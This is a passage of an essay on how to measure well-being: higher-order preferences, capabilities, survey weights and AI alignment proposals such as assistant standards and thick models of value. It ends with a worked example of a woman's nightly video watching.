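Sen suggested looking at how people rank their own preferences. Someone may prefer steak to lentils but wish they didn't. Such a ranking reflects what a person "would like his preference to be", in words that Silva-Leander quotes. It distinguishes a smoker who wants to be rid of the craving from one who is happy with it, even though both buy the same cigarettes.

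In their 2012 surveys, Benjamin and colleagues asked people which option they would choose and then which they would want themselves to choose. The answers differed in 28% of cases, so philosophers aren't the only people who distinguish between the two.

It is less clear that the higher-level wish is a better guide to benefit. The steak eater may wish to prefer lentils for the sake of the cattle, which is a commitment and not a view about their own good. Shame can also produce such wishes. A girl whose parents taught her that dancing is sinful may sincerely wish she didn't enjoy it, and she would probably be worse off if the wish came true. A system that can change what people want may also be able to change what they want to want. Silva-Leander's formal version avoids some of these problems by defining the higher ranking as one that members of a group share, based on their common interest.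 This definition suits moral principles but leaves out the smoker's private wish to quit.

### What people are able to do and be

Sen and Nussbaum's capability approach assesses people's lives rather than their mental states. It looks at what a person is able to do and be, such as being well nourished, reading, moving about safely or taking part in politics. Because it considers ability as well as achievement, it distinguishes a person who fasts from a person who has no food, even if both eat equally little, since the person fasting could have eaten.

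Sen's capability approach handles adaptation better than any of the measures above. It still counts a widow's anaemia when she calls herself healthy, and a girl's inability to read when she has stopped wanting to go to school. Sugden's proposal also values opportunity, but it counts every extra option, while Sen counts only the opportunities that people have reason to value.

Somebody then has to decide which abilities count. Nussbaum defends a definite list, while Sen leaves the decision to public discussion. Even with an agreed list, the abilities need weights. Suppose one region scores 0.8 for health and 0.5 for education, and another scores 0.6 and 0.75. The first region ranks higher only if health gets more than about 56% of the weight. The economist Martin Ravallion objected in 2010 that indices inspired by Sen, such as the United Nations' Human Development Index, lack the kind of justification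 economists have for using market prices as weights.

Silva-Leander accepts that the question is legitimate and looks for an answer in a weaker theory of revealed preference. It assumes that each person who chooses $x$ over $y$ does so from self-interest, from a reasoned ranking that the group shares, or from both. Let $p$ be the chance that self-interest favoured $x$ for any one of them, and suppose these chances are independent. If the shared ranking did not favour $x$, then self-interest must have favoured it for all $n$ of them, so

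$$\Pr(\text{the shared ranking favours } x) \ge 1 - p^n.$$

With $p = 0.6$, this is at least 40% for one person and over 99% for ten who agree. The figure for ten holds only if they choose independently. They may all take the cake because people like sugar, in which case their agreement is no evidence of any principle.

The weights could also come from surveys like those of Benjamin and colleagues, who suggest that their method could help build an index of well-being. They estimate that a point of expected happiness counts about four times as much as a point of purpose and nearly eight times as much as a point of status. This way of choosing weights is principled, but it assumes that hypothetical choices show what matters for welfare. It also counts gains in status as benefits, though people mostly make them at each other's expense.

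Ravallion's comparison with market prices is also less damaging than it sounds, because prices are good weights only if people's purchases reveal what benefits them, which is the premise in dispute. A more practical difficulty is that researchers can see what people do but not everything they could have done. For example, to find out whether someone who never votes could have voted, researchers have to ask that person or look for obstacles to voting.

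### Standards for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would train AI systems to meet the standards of a good assistant instead of satisfying the user's preferences. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, or that a preference in one setting carries over to another. When a choice is hard because neither option is better, it helps the person understand the options without pretending to know the answer. It lets people's values change but doesn't manipulate people, and it refuses to help them hurt others.

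This makes incomplete and changing preferences much easier to handle, because the assistant doesn't need a single ranking that covers a person's whole life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that developers already do something like this. When raters compare two answers, they usually judge which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which they would enjoy. On this reading, their choices are evidence about a standard.

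The October 2026 study gives some reason for caution about that evidence. Raters rewarded length, formatting and the absence of refusals, and they also judged longer answers more factual. A developer who asks raters to judge factuality may therefore train a system to write longer answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a critical review and research agenda, and they don't report an experiment comparing an assistant trained on such standards with one trained on preferences.

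They also leave open who sets the standards, beyond saying that everyone affected should negotiate them. They reject deciding by a simple majority of raters, because the majority may not notice an insult aimed at a minority, and suggest that the people most at risk should sometimes have more say, or even a veto. Such a negotiation is easier to imagine for an assistant than for a feed, because most people have some idea of what a good assistant does, but they may not agree on whether a feed should inform its users, entertain them or keep them in touch with friends.

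Meeting a standard also does not guarantee a benefit. An accountant can follow every rule of the profession while the client loses money. These standards may be a better target for designers than preferences are, but finding out whether users are better off still requires another measure.

Researchers who write about aligning AI with human values seem mostly not to have taken this route. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers and found that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

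### Thick models of value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want systems to represent values in a form that keeps the reasons behind a choice, which they call a thick model of value. A utility function can record that someone put work before friends, but not whether they did so out of ambition or under pressure. A thick model would limit what can count as a value without deciding which values people should hold, much as a grammar limits what counts as a sentence without deciding what people write.

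They set three requirements. The model should distinguish values from addictions, fads and passing tastes. It should represent values that people hold together, such as trust within a community. And it should apply a value to new situations by keeping track of why it matters. In one of their examples, an assistant asked a health question works out that the user wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life.

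If such a model worked, it would solve a large part of the problem. However, the first requirement is very close to what the model was supposed to deliver. Edelman and colleagues explain it with examples that most people would recognise as legitimate values, such as love and responsibility. That brings back the dispute over who writes the list, and it disadvantages anyone with unusual values. In comparing the approaches, they describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. They compare the real failures of systems that millions of people use with the hoped-for results of systems that hardly exist yet, so the comparison can't show that thick models would do better.

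In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) make human flourishing a target for AI systems, by which they mean a mixture of health, satisfaction, purpose, character and close relationships. They recognise that a system with a fixed idea of the good life could become paternalistic, so they propose that people should authorise the guidance they get. Someone who wants a system that simply follows instructions could then have one. This is a sensible safeguard, but which idea of flourishing applies still depends on a choice, and people can make that choice carelessly or under outside influence too.

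### What choices still do better

People answering a survey can say that everything is important to them. In the data that Chen and colleagues used, participants gave five of the seven qualities an average importance above 75 out of 100. Choices force trade-offs, and when people have to live with the result, they have a reason to choose carefully. Benjamin and colleagues relied on hypothetical questions in 2012, and they count the lack of real consequences as a limitation of their work. They also note that temptation, social pressure or bargaining within a family can push real choices away from what people prefer, in which case a survey may be more informative.

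Choices are also easy to observe. Shop receipts and app logs record them, whereas the colonoscopy researchers needed a report from each patient every minute.

The best argument for relying on people's choices is more about limiting power than about accuracy. If officials or companies may overrule people whenever another measure gives a different answer, whoever picks the measure has a lot of power over them. Kahneman and colleagues, whose experiments are among the strongest evidence that people choose badly, reject the claim that people should be left alone because they know what is good for them. They think a better case rests on the value of freedom and the risk that those with power will abuse it. This is a strong reason to let people choose the longer cold-water trial, but not to count the extra 30 seconds as a benefit. It is also a weak defense for a company that designed the choice.

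### Two hours of video

Suppose Nadia watches two hours of short videos every night and says one hour would be better. If she stopped after an hour, she would go to sleep. Here is how each measure would treat the second hour.

| Measure | What an analyst would look at | Is the second hour good for her? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | She could stop after an hour and doesn't | Yes |
| Experienced utility | How she feels that evening and the next day | Depends on how tired it makes her |
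| Remembered utility | How she rates the evening afterwards | Probably not |
| Stated preference | What she says | No |
| Ranking of preferences | Whether she wishes she didn't want it | Not if she does |
| Capabilities | Whether she is able to stop, and what she could do instead | Depends on what it stops her doing |
| Standards for a role | How the app treats her | No direct answer |
| Thick model of value | What she values about watching, and whether the second hour serves it | Depends on the answer |

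The comparison in the second row can be close. Suppose Nadia reports her mood on a scale from −5 to 5, and it averages 3 in the first hour and 1 in the second. Sleep counts as neutral, so the second hour adds 1 unit that evening. If an extra hour of sleep would raise her mood by 0.1 throughout the next 16 waking hours, it is worth 1.6 units and she should stop, but if it would raise her mood by only 0.05, it is worth 0.8 and she should carry on. It would take a great many reports to tell whether the effect is 0.1 or 0.05.

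Her memory could favour stopping in either case. Suppose her best moment is a 4, and her mood is 2 at the end of the first hour and 0.5 at the end of the second. Averaging the best and last moments gives 3 for the short evening and 2.25 for the long one. So Nadia may say that one hour would be better because the long evenings end flatly, even if they contain more enjoyment in total. She may also say the same thing because she thinks watching videos is a waste of time and feels she ought to stop, or because she is exhausted at work. Only the last of these reasons clearly suggests that the second hour is bad for her.

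Capabilities depend on other facts. If Nadia is a carer who can't leave the house in the evening, watching an hour less video gives her nothing else to do, and her problem is that nobody can take over from her. If she has friends to see but can't get away from the app, the app is the problem. A thick model would have to include her reasons for watching. If she and her sister send each other funny videos, she may find enough to send in twenty minutes.

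The app's designers can act before settling all this. They could ask Nadia in the afternoon whether she wants a one-hour limit, and make the limit slightly slow to lift. A good assistant would probably do that. This approach acts on what she says, and Sugden could accept it as one more opportunity, provided she sets the limit herself. Bernheim and Rangel's method would leave one hour and two hours unranked if she chose the limit in the afternoon and lifted it at night. If she keeps the limit for a month and sleeps better, that is decent evidence that the second hour wasn't benefiting her. If she lifts it every night, feels fine the next day and still says one hour would be better, it would be worth asking her what she means by "better".
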